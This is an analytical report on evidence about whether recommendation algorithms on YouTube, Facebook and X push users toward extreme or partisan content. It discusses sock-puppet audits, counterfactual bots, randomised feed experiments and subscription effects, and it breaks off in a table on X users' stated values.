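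To score videos, Haroon and colleagues looked at people who had shared them on Twitter and counted how many well-known partisan accounts those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R is the number of very right-wing accounts followed and L the number of very left-wing ones, so the score runs from −1 to +1. The home page matched the puppets' politics fairly closely. The first suggestion was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right puppets, and a very-left video for 58.0% of very-left ones.

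Following "Up next" changed the slant very little. Over the trail, the average score of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and the corresponding score for very-left puppets moved from −0.75 to −0.79. A score of +0.77 corresponds to about 7.7 right-wing accounts for each left-wing one, and +0.79 to about 8.5. The changes are statistically significant because there were so many puppets, but Haroon and colleagues reasonably treat them as unimportant. These averages cover only videos already classed as very right or very left, so the very-right score had to stay between +0.6 and +1.

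The score also measures how partisan a video's audience is, not how harmful the video is. A Republican senator's speech could score as high as a white supremacist's. Haroon and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classified as problematic. The share of "Up next" suggestions that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Overall, 36.1% of the puppets received at least one such suggestion, as did 32% of those trained on centrist videos.

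The 36.1% is compatible with the 2.5% and less alarming than it sounds. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of producing a problematic channel, about a third of puppets will meet at least one. The lists of problematic channels are also broad, and include socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white-identitarian ones. Even so, the doubling is a real increase with depth, and it occurred among puppets that had watched none of these channels in training.

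The puppets always followed the suggestion, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how real users respond. The same limitation applies to *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Its bots ran more than 12,000 sessions, each starting from a random video in YouTube's national news section and letting autoplay choose the next four. The bots had no viewing history, so they represent a new user who never overrides autoplay.

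### The amplification paradox

By 2023, then, bots that followed recommendations were meeting more problematic channels as they went, while people's browsing records showed no such progression. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked how a recommender could favour extreme content without driving people to consume it. (Horta Ribeiro had also led the 2019 audit that tracked commenters.)

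A small simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a fixed appeal for each user, and the extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few users. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar past choices and offers 20 items based on what those ten consumed.

In the first simulation, users ignored their tastes and picked at random from the 20 suggestions, much as a sock puppet does. For a user who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of suggestions rose from roughly 13% to 17% over 20 steps. The share began close to the random baseline, since far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. Users who started in the centre also saw more and more far-left and far-right items.

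In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick items that appealed to them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the results with a simulated world without a recommender, in which each user chooses from the whole catalogue:

baseline share of a topic = total appeal of the topic's items to the user ÷ total appeal of all items to the user

If far-right items have 10% of the catalogue's total appeal for someone (the baseline) but make up 15% of what they consume, the recommender has amplified them. On average, this never happened. People who started in the centre rarely chose extreme items, so the recommender learned to offer fewer, and consumption of extreme topics stayed below the baseline. This explanation depends on extreme content being niche, not on it being extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same might happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

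This resolves much of the apparent conflict. The sock puppets measured exposure under a rule that no human follows, and the panel measured consumption, so both results can be correct. But we can't tell from the model whether YouTube works this way. Its makers tried one set of parameters and call the result something like an "existence proof". They also held everybody's tastes fixed, so a user in the model can't acquire a taste for the far right by watching it, which is what Tufekci feared.

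### How the counterfactual bots worked

Earlier studies lacked a comparison between a real person and a bot that had the same viewing history but followed the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues started with a later Nielsen panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022. From users who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they extracted 24,871 sequences of 120 videos and grouped them by the kind of news people watched. About 66% of the sequences were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were heavily far-right. The team oversampled the far-right group, ending up with 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They call these 125 "focal users".

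They sensibly assigned the histories to groups using only the first 60 videos. If they had picked people for watching far-right videos throughout, the selection itself would have made the second half of each history extreme, and any bot that stopped following the history would have looked moderate by comparison.

For each focal user, the experiment then ran as follows:

1. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the user's first 60 videos in the same order, with viewing times and pauses based on the user's own. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
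2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the user's next 60 videos.
3. The other three watched 60 videos chosen by a rule. One always took the top "Up next" suggestion, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.
4. The researchers repeated the procedure about 2.6 times per user on average, since YouTube's suggestions vary from one run to the next. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

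Every video received the partisan score of its channel. Scores average zero, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. A video counts as far-right above 0.16, or two standard deviations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then defined a user's preference as a gap between two paths:

preference = score on the real user's path − score on the rule-following bot's path

A positive gap means the real user watched more right-leaning videos than the bot did. The team estimated the gap with a regression that also included the number of steps since the bots separated and the number of centrist, right and far-right videos in the shared history.

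| Rule the bot followed | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top "Up next" suggestion | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar suggestion | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random home-page suggestion | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so the real path leaned further right than the recommender's path under every rule. The estimates are the regression's intercepts, and the gap for each person depends on what they had watched. Each far-right video in the shared history widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so ten more such videos added about as much as the "Up next" estimate. For centrist users the differences were small.

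The gap between the bots and the people they copied did not detectably change as the bots followed more suggestions. If the rabbit-hole claim were right, the bots should have become steadily more extreme relative to those people.

The team found similar results for heavy viewers of far-left channels, and again when the 17 most far-right bots each subscribed to its user's three most-watched channels. In the earlier panel, bursts of far-right viewing had predicted more far-right viewing later, so the team also looked at people who had watched such a burst just before the bots separated. After most bursts, the real users moved further away from the rule-following bots, which suggests that the users' own interests had shifted rather than that the recommender had overreacted.

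### How quickly the recommender forgets

A second experiment tested whether YouTube keeps suggesting far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Each bot followed one of 44 far-right viewing histories for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist user's.

The sidebar adjusted quickly, as expected given its reliance on the current video. Within about 30 videos, its suggestions were indistinguishable from those shown to a centrist, however long the far-right history had been. The home page adjusted more slowly. Its average score became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a small proportion of far-right suggestions remained after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with the longer history.

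Those leftover suggestions are probably the clearest sign of algorithmic push in the study, since the bots had stopped choosing far-right videos. They may matter more for people than for bots. After the switch, the bots never clicked on a far-right video again, but someone trying to break a habit has to ignore the suggestion each time it appears.

### What the gap measures

The paper describes the missing counterfactual as what a user would have viewed "in the absence of algorithmic recommendations". None of the four bots provides that. Three follow only recommendations. The fourth copies a person who was using YouTube normally, with suggestions on the home page and in the sidebar, so some of the videos on the "real" path are there because YouTube suggested them.

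Let U be the average partisan score of what a person ordinarily watches, R the score if she followed only the recommender's suggestions, and N the score if YouTube had no recommender. The experiment estimates U − R, but algorithmic push is U − N.

Suppose U is 0.16 and R is 0.13, so the gap is 0.03, close to the "Up next" estimate. The recommender has made her viewing considerably more partisan if N is 0.10, and less partisan if N is 0.20. The bot experiment would measure the same gap in either case, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues would call it her preference.

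The first case could easily arise if people click selectively. Suppose one suggestion in 30 is for a far-right channel and a man always clicks on it. A bot that picks at random will usually land on something else, so its path will look moderate while his looks extreme. He might never have found those channels without the suggestions. If so, both the suggestions and his choices were necessary, but the subtraction attributes the whole difference to him. Chen and colleagues found some selective clicking of this kind among viewers of extremist channels.

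The result for heavy partisans is also nearly automatic. The average video in the scoring system scores zero, so randomly chosen videos would also have been more moderate than these users' own choices, probably by a wider margin. The same is true of almost any source broader than a far-right viewer's own diet. The recommender still served far-right viewers more far-right content than random choice would have, so its suggestions count as amplification against that baseline, though they count as moderation against the users' own choices. In the forgetting experiment, bots that stayed on a far-right path had sidebars almost as partisan at the end as during the first 30 videos.

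The experiment is still informative. It tests whether a passive viewer who lets YouTube choose ends up watching worse videos than she would have chosen herself, and the results gave that version of the rabbit-hole story little support. N may also not be far below U, since Chen and colleagues could trace few views of alternative and extremist channels to recommendations, though their count left out the home page. But the headline of the Annenberg School for Communication's news release, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, goes well beyond what a comparison of U with R can establish. The bots have no beliefs to change, and the histories they copied began after many of the users had presumably formed their tastes.

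Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. The histories came from desktop computers, and the bots replayed them in early 2023, when the recommendations may have differed from those the users had seen. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, because nobody can rebuild the earlier system to test it with bots.

### Whom the averages could miss

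An average gap near zero for centrist users is reassuring about most of them, but it is weak evidence about rare cases because the main experiment included only 32 centrist histories. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 1% of participants had a rabbit-hole event that ended at an extremist channel. If 1% of centrist viewers were similarly susceptible, a random sample of 32 would include none of them about 72% of the time.

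The far-right group is larger, but it includes fewer people than its 93 "focal users" suggest. The researchers drew them from 144 heavily far-right histories that came from only 90 people, so some of the focal users must be the same person at different times. The narrow intervals in the table come from comparing thousands of individual videos, and they may mislead readers about how many people the results describe.

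The regressions also explain only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap. Much of the rest is probably ordinary variation from one video to the next, but some users could still have received suggestions more extreme than what they chose for themselves. We can't determine how many from an average.

The experiment on X shows how this can happen. Morosini and colleagues varied the age, gender or location of accounts with the same persona, and found almost no effect on the feed when they pooled all 14 personas. Within single personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce. The same change brought some kinds of user more of a given type of content and others less, so the effects cancelled out in the pooled results. This is a good reason to ask for results by type of user, although it isn't evidence about YouTube.

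*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in 2022 and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. It compared 52 people whose support for illegal or violent political action had risen unusually fast with 286 whose views had been fairly stable. The first group watched videos with 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more angry language. But the first group's exposure to angry language fell by 31% over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a steady move toward angrier videos. The study has no record of what YouTube recommended, so we can't tell how either group found its videos.

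### Later evidence

No one appears to have directly replicated the counterfactual-bot experiment. In the closest study, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) compared what YouTube offers people who choose for themselves with what it offers people who follow a fixed rule. They found mild ideological echo chambers, which they attribute mainly to users' behaviour, and no path towards increasingly extreme videos.

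Brown and colleagues did find what they call "content rabbit holes", which they attribute to the algorithm, but these are runs of similar videos, which this report calls filter bubbles. Their agreement with Hosseinmardi and colleagues is encouraging, particularly because Brown's team used real people. But the team circulated an earlier version in 2022, so despite its date the study isn't a new test of YouTube's current system.

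Better evidence would probably have to come from the platforms. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a fairly modest change to their records. Recommenders often choose partly at random, so the system might have had a 60% chance of showing our viewer a fasting video and a 40% chance of showing her a recipe. If the platform logged both options, their relative probabilities and which one she saw, researchers could use this randomness to estimate how the recommendation affected what she did next. They wouldn't need to know her prior tastes or how the algorithm chose the pair.

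This would remove much of the guesswork about what each person was already looking for. But it still compares one suggestion with another the algorithm might have made, so we would learn more about the effect of milder suggestions than of having none.

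## What happens when recommendations are assigned at random?

The evidence so far comes from people who chose what to watch and from bots that followed a rule. Several teams have instead randomly assigned recommendations to real people. Their experiments show that recommendations change what people see, and often what they watch or whom they follow, but opinions mostly don't change over days or months. The main exception is a 2023 experiment on X, in which switching the algorithm on moved political opinions slightly to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The best-known earlier experiment had only switched an algorithm off, so it could have missed a similar effect.

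### What a coin toss adds

Suppose a researcher finds that people whose feeds are full of partisan videos hold more extreme views than people with balanced feeds. That difference has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the feed + difference that would have existed anyway

The last term is self-selection. A recommender gives partisan feeds to people who have already watched partisan videos, so the people who get partisan feeds differed from those who don't before the study began. If the researcher instead assigns feeds by coin toss, both groups contain about the same mix of opinions, ages and viewing histories. The last term is then zero apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

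People in both groups still choose what to open. Random assignment only makes eager and reluctant viewers about equally common in each group. If earlier recommendations shaped everyone who takes part, that influence is present in both groups and the comparison does not measure it.

### A copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues ran four such experiments between 2021 and 2024, recruiting 8,883 Americans. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and adapted its recommendations from YouTube's.

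In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. They were randomly assigned to see either balanced suggestions (two on the same side as the current video and two on the other) or slanted ones (three on the same side and one on the other). Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned a side. All participants answered questions about the issue roughly a week before watching and again right after.

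The suggestions changed what people watched. On average, liberals with slanted suggestions chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones. Conservatives with slanted suggestions chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones, about the shift expected if they had picked at random. This is good evidence that a recommender can influence what people watch, but the site made such a result likely because participants could pick only from the four suggestions. On YouTube, they could have searched for something else or opened a channel they subscribe to.

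Slanted recommendations barely changed opinions. Liu and colleagues scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments were large enough to reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They detected an effect on policy opinions in only two comparisons, both among YouGov panel members who watched videos about the minimum wage. Conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. That experiment was the largest, so the others may have missed effects of a similar size.

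The opening video had a clearer influence. Among moderates who were shown slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video finished slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The survey could therefore detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment tested a rabbit hole directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions.

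Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects that take months or years, effects on a small susceptible group, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's system. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations weren't based on each person's viewing history. The team also avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, because promoting them to participants would have raised serious ethical problems. That was sensible, but it means the experiments tested persuasion on ordinary policy questions such as the minimum wage, where changing someone's mind does them no harm.

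### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first.

Users given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw considerably different content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's algorithm therefore amplified uncivil content and reduced content from untrustworthy sources, so whether it amplified "harmful content" depends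 on which kind is meant.

After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in political polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation. The researchers suggested that three months might be too short to see an effect. They also noted that the friends of people in the time-ordered group still used the algorithmic feed, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on.

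Meta also complicated the experiment by changing the algorithm while it was running. From around early November 2020, it introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, cites an estimate that these measures cut the untrustworthy share of ordinary feeds by about 24%. Undoing a cut of that size would narrow the gap between the two feeds but not close it. If the time-ordered feed had 1.67 times as much untrustworthy content as the algorithmic one with the measures in place, it would have had about 1.27 times as much without them (1.67 × 0.76).

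Other experiments in the same project had similar results. Hiding reshared posts greatly reduced the political news that people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but Andrew Guess reported "limited evidence" of any effect on attitudes or behaviour off the platform (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Iyer describes another in which cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

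The experiment most directly concerned with harmful material is *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which removed posts from some users' feeds if the source had repeatedly published misinformation. This reduced exposure to those sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from them.

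Rizoiu points out that the change was small, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The experiment also covered only sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. Still, those three posts probably had little effect on the average user's opinions in late 2020.

In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests that people who encounter harmful content already hold strong views and may deliberately look for material that reinforces them. As with the YouTube studies, this self-selection explanation may well be right, but it leaves open where those views came from.

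### Moving hostile posts up and down

Most platforms don't offer this kind of access, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that testing a platform's features in real life generally requires its cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on X without the platform's cooperation during the 2024 presidential campaign.

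The study's 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and classed the post as hostile if it showed at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feed was unaltered.

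The team's earlier preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by 23% in the other. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than the control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The team equates each change to about three years of the long-term rise in animosity between American partisans. People also felt angrier and sadder when they saw more hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

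Somewhat oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ greatly in size, and both intervals nearly reach zero. Even so, the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility, and about three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any change to their experience of X.

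Piccardi and colleagues tested their own re-ranking, so their result shows how seeing more or fewer hostile posts can affect people, but not how many of those posts X's algorithm adds.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm itself, again without the company's help. This was possible because X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

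YouGov recruited active American users of X in July 2023. Of these, 76% were already using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed, whether or not they stayed on it, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but slightly understates the effect on those who complied.

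The design amounts to two experiments. One group of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and one group of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed switched it off. The other group in each experiment changed nothing. The table shows the averages for all four groups at the end.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
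|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on produced a statistically significant increase in every figure in the table, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Because some results in a long survey can be significant by chance, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This is a small effect, roughly enough to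 move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th. The estimate for switching it off was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other). The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

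The researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and posts by political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%. The share of posts from news organisations fell the most, from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one.

Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. Switching feeds brought only about three more conservative posts per hundred, along with far less news. Because both changes happened together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the shift in opinions.

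The algorithm could have moved users towards conservative positions without being designed to. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it promotes whatever content engages people, which in this period happened to be more conservative. Consistent with this, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one.

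### Why switching off can show nothing

In the table, people who switched the algorithm on, people who had used it all along and people who had just switched it off gave similar answers. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. This is what one would expect if the algorithm's influence builds up within weeks and lasts after people switch it off.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect lasts partly because users follow accounts it shows them. A user who likes a post from an unfamiliar account may follow that account, and its posts will keep appearing after she switches the algorithm off.

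Suppose fasting posts make up 1% of our viewer's chronological feed on a site like X. She switches the algorithm on, and they rise to 3%. She follows two of the accounts she has discovered and then switches the algorithm off, but because of those two accounts her chronological feed now contains 2.5%. (These figures are invented.) The full effect is the sum of a part that disappears when she switches off and a part that stays:

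full effect (3 − 1) = part that disappears (3 − 2.5) + part that stays (2.5 − 1)

An experiment that only turns off the algorithm would measure a drop of 0.5 percentage points and miss the other 1.5.

The follows are a plausible explanation, with modest direct evidence to support it. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't, a difference that didn't exist beforehand. But the interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share of people following a conservative account is also uncertain, because it comes from only the 556 chronological-feed users who let the researchers look up whom they followed, and it represents about ten people.

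Opinions could also persist regardless of which accounts people follow. Someone who has come to distrust the investigations of Trump may keep distrusting them for at least seven weeks after the posts stop.

The asymmetry may simply reflect differences between the people in the two experiments. Users of the chronological feed had mostly chosen it deliberately, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Many of the chronological users had presumably also tried the default feed before, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they first encounter the algorithm. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random half of a group and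 later switch it off again for some of those people.

Even with that doubt, the result changes how much we can learn from the Facebook experiment. Most of Guess and colleagues' participants had probably used the algorithmic feed for years before the researchers took it away, and they kept the friends, pages and groups they had acquired in that time. Their opinions might not have changed because the algorithm had never influenced them, or because it already had and the effect lasted. A regulator can still infer from the null result that forcing a platform to switch its algorithm off for three months would probably change opinions very little, but she can't infer whether the algorithm affected people in the first place. The same limitation would apply to an experiment that took a feature away from long-standing users of an AI assistant.

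Lingering follows are unlikely to explain the null result from Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, who removed untrustworthy sources' posts from people's feeds. People's opinions may already have been set, or the posts may never have had an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues also cite as support an earlier study that had people deactivate Facebook in 2018 and found that their political polarisation fell. This fits the explanation, because deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. But it also cuts them off from everything else on Facebook, so it is weak evidence about follows in particular.

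As with follows, some of the YouTube subscriptions that Chen and colleagues recorded may have begun with a recommendation.

### Opinions, engagement and harm

Most of the outcomes in these experiments measure opinions or engagement, not exposure to harmful content. After switching on X's algorithm, some people ranked inflation and immigration among the most important issues, which is an ordinary political view. Spending more time on X doesn't imply that someone is seeing anything dangerous either. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, so their categories don't distinguish a conservative activist's call for lower taxes from an incitement to violence.

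A feed can show someone a great deal of abuse, which may harm her even if it doesn't change her opinions. The lack of attitude change in the Meta experiments is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

One experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), did measure toxic content directly. A platform replaced some users' personalised recommendations with average content from its full library of posts. Toxic posts then made up a smaller share of what users saw if they had previously seen many of them, and a larger share if they had seen few. This was partly inevitable, since an average feed contains an average amount of toxicity, but it shows that personalisation had been concentrating toxic posts on particular users, mostly in response to their own past behaviour, while protecting others from them. Self-selection and algorithmic push were acting together, and an average across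 all users would have hidden much of their combined effect.

None of these experiments tested the original rabbit-hole claim, that recommendations lead people with no interest in extremist channels to start watching them. Chen and colleagues found that 1% of their participants had a rabbit-hole event ending at an extremist channel. To have a good chance of detecting a recommender that doubled that share to 2%, researchers would need viewing records from about 2,300 people in each group. In total, that is roughly four times as many people as Chen and colleagues recorded.

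## Do subscriptions and clicks show what a user wanted?

No one appears to have run an experiment of that size, so most claims about what YouTube viewers wanted rest on what they did, such as the channels they subscribed to and the videos they clicked on. Neither is a reliable sign of what they wanted, because an earlier recommendation may have led to the subscription, and people click on and reply to plenty of things they dislike. There is decent evidence that many viewers of far-right channels had a taste for such material that extended well beyond YouTube, but much less evidence about where they acquired it.

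### When a recommendation leads to a subscription

Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. If researchers compare only patients who had the same blood pressure at the end of the trial, the drug will seem to do almost nothing, because the comparison removes the drop in blood pressure that prevents strokes. Blood pressure here is a *post-treatment variable*, a measure that the treatment may have changed.

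A subscription can also be a post-treatment variable, with the recommender as the treatment. For example, a viewer may watch a video YouTube suggests from an unfamiliar channel and then subscribe. The subscription brings her more suggestions from that channel, which she also watches. Another viewer may subscribe without any suggestion from YouTube because he already liked the channel's host, and his record would look the same as hers.

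The effect of recommendations on viewing therefore includes some views that don't look like the result of a recommendation:

full effect = views straight from a recommendation + later views due to subscriptions that recommendations produced

Researchers who exclude a channel's subscribers miss what people watch after subscribing. Chen and colleagues excluded subscribers when counting rabbit-hole events, which is reasonable for counting new discoveries, since subscribers already know the channel. But without the two subscription conditions, 5.4% of participants would have had an event instead of 3.0%, and neither figure includes what those people went on to watch.

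The problem continues after recording begins, because the researchers determined subscription status from the subscribe button each time a person opened a video. If someone followed a recommendation to an extremist channel in August and then subscribed, the first visit could count as a rabbit-hole event, but everything they watched on that channel from then until December would count as a subscriber's viewing.

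### Ten subscribers and a thousand views

This invented example shows how much a study can miss by starting late. In year one, YouTube recommends an extremist channel to 100 people who have never watched anything like it. Ten of them watch it, enjoy it and subscribe. In year two, each of the ten watches 100 of the channel's videos.

Researchers who start recording in year two will count 1,000 views by subscribers and no rabbit-hole events. They would get the same result if the ten had found the channel in other ways:

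| What happened in year one | Subscriber views in year two | Rabbit-hole events in year two | Year-two views caused by the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subscribed after a recommendation and would not have found the channel otherwise | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All ten subscribed after a recommendation, but six would have found the channel anyway | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| All ten searched for the channel by name | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

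If the other 90 people ignore the channel again in year two, the researchers may also wrongly conclude that such recommendations have no effect on non-subscribers, even though the same recommendation won over one person in ten the year before.

Counting every subscriber as pushed by the algorithm would be just as wrong. Subscribers did most of the viewing in Chen and colleagues' study, so the viewing records alone fit almost any division between self-selection and algorithmic push. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know when each person subscribed and how they found the first video. YouTube presumably has this information. Outside researchers could get some of it by recruiting people when they first open an account, but it would take a long time for enough of those people to find an extremist channel.

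### Evidence that the taste came first

Users' prior attitudes, as well as their subscriptions, support the argument for self-selection. Chen and colleagues' participants had answered questions about sexism and racial resentment long before the recording began, and those answers predicted what they watched. The attitudes were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the questions in 2020, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism.

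This makes it unlikely that large numbers of people changed their views between the two surveys. It is weaker evidence about the audience for extremist channels, which was so small that a dozen converts would barely affect a correlation based on the whole sample. It also doesn't show where the views people held in 2018 came from.

Arrivals from other sites are stronger evidence of what a user wanted, at least for individual views. If someone opens a video from a link on Breitbart, YouTube's recommender didn't choose it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that when people opened a right-wing or far-right video directly after visiting a news site, that site was right-wing or far-right about half the time. People who go to a channel's own page also usually know what they are looking for, and 6.9% of far-right views started there, compared with 1.7% of centrist views.

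The researchers treat their figure for outside links as an upper limit, because a viewer with several tabs open may have looked at a news site in one and then followed a suggestion in another. We also can't tell from a deliberate visit how the habit began. The ten subscribers in the invented example might bookmark the channel and never need another recommendation.

The same researchers found that people who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Viewers of "anti-woke" channels were 2.2 times as likely. This is probably the best argument for self-selection, since YouTube has no control over what people read elsewhere.

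Comparing far-right viewers with all users on visits to far-right websites has two weaknesses. Somebody who discovered far-right politics on YouTube might later start reading far-right websites, and the published comparison doesn't establish which came first. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. If 10% of all users visited far-right sites (an invented figure), a threefold ratio would mean that 30% of far-right viewers did, and the other 70% showed no sign of interest in far-right content outside YouTube.

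Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closest to observing how the audience formed, by tracking people from month to month between 2016 and 2019. About 1% of those who mainly watched centrist news channels in one month mainly watched far-right channels in the next, compared with about 4% of those who mainly watched right-wing channels. Some of these moves were trivial, because a person needed only a minute of political viewing in a month to be classified. But 1% a month could add up over four years if the people who moved tended to stay.

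On balance, these findings make it unlikely that most viewers of far-right channels were uninterested people whom YouTube converted. Recommendations could still have introduced a minority of viewers, possibly a large one, to channels they would otherwise have missed.

### What X users value and what they reply to

People may also click on or reply to something without wanting more of it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users of X said they valued with what the platform showed them. In September and October 2024, participants answered questions about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and obedience to rules. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

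The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be amplified in the "For You" feed. They correlated each person's ranking of the 19 values with other rankings of the same values, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a person's values and those in posts from accounts she followed was 0.30. But the correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15. The results for different kinds of engagement suggest a possible reason:

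| Compared with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
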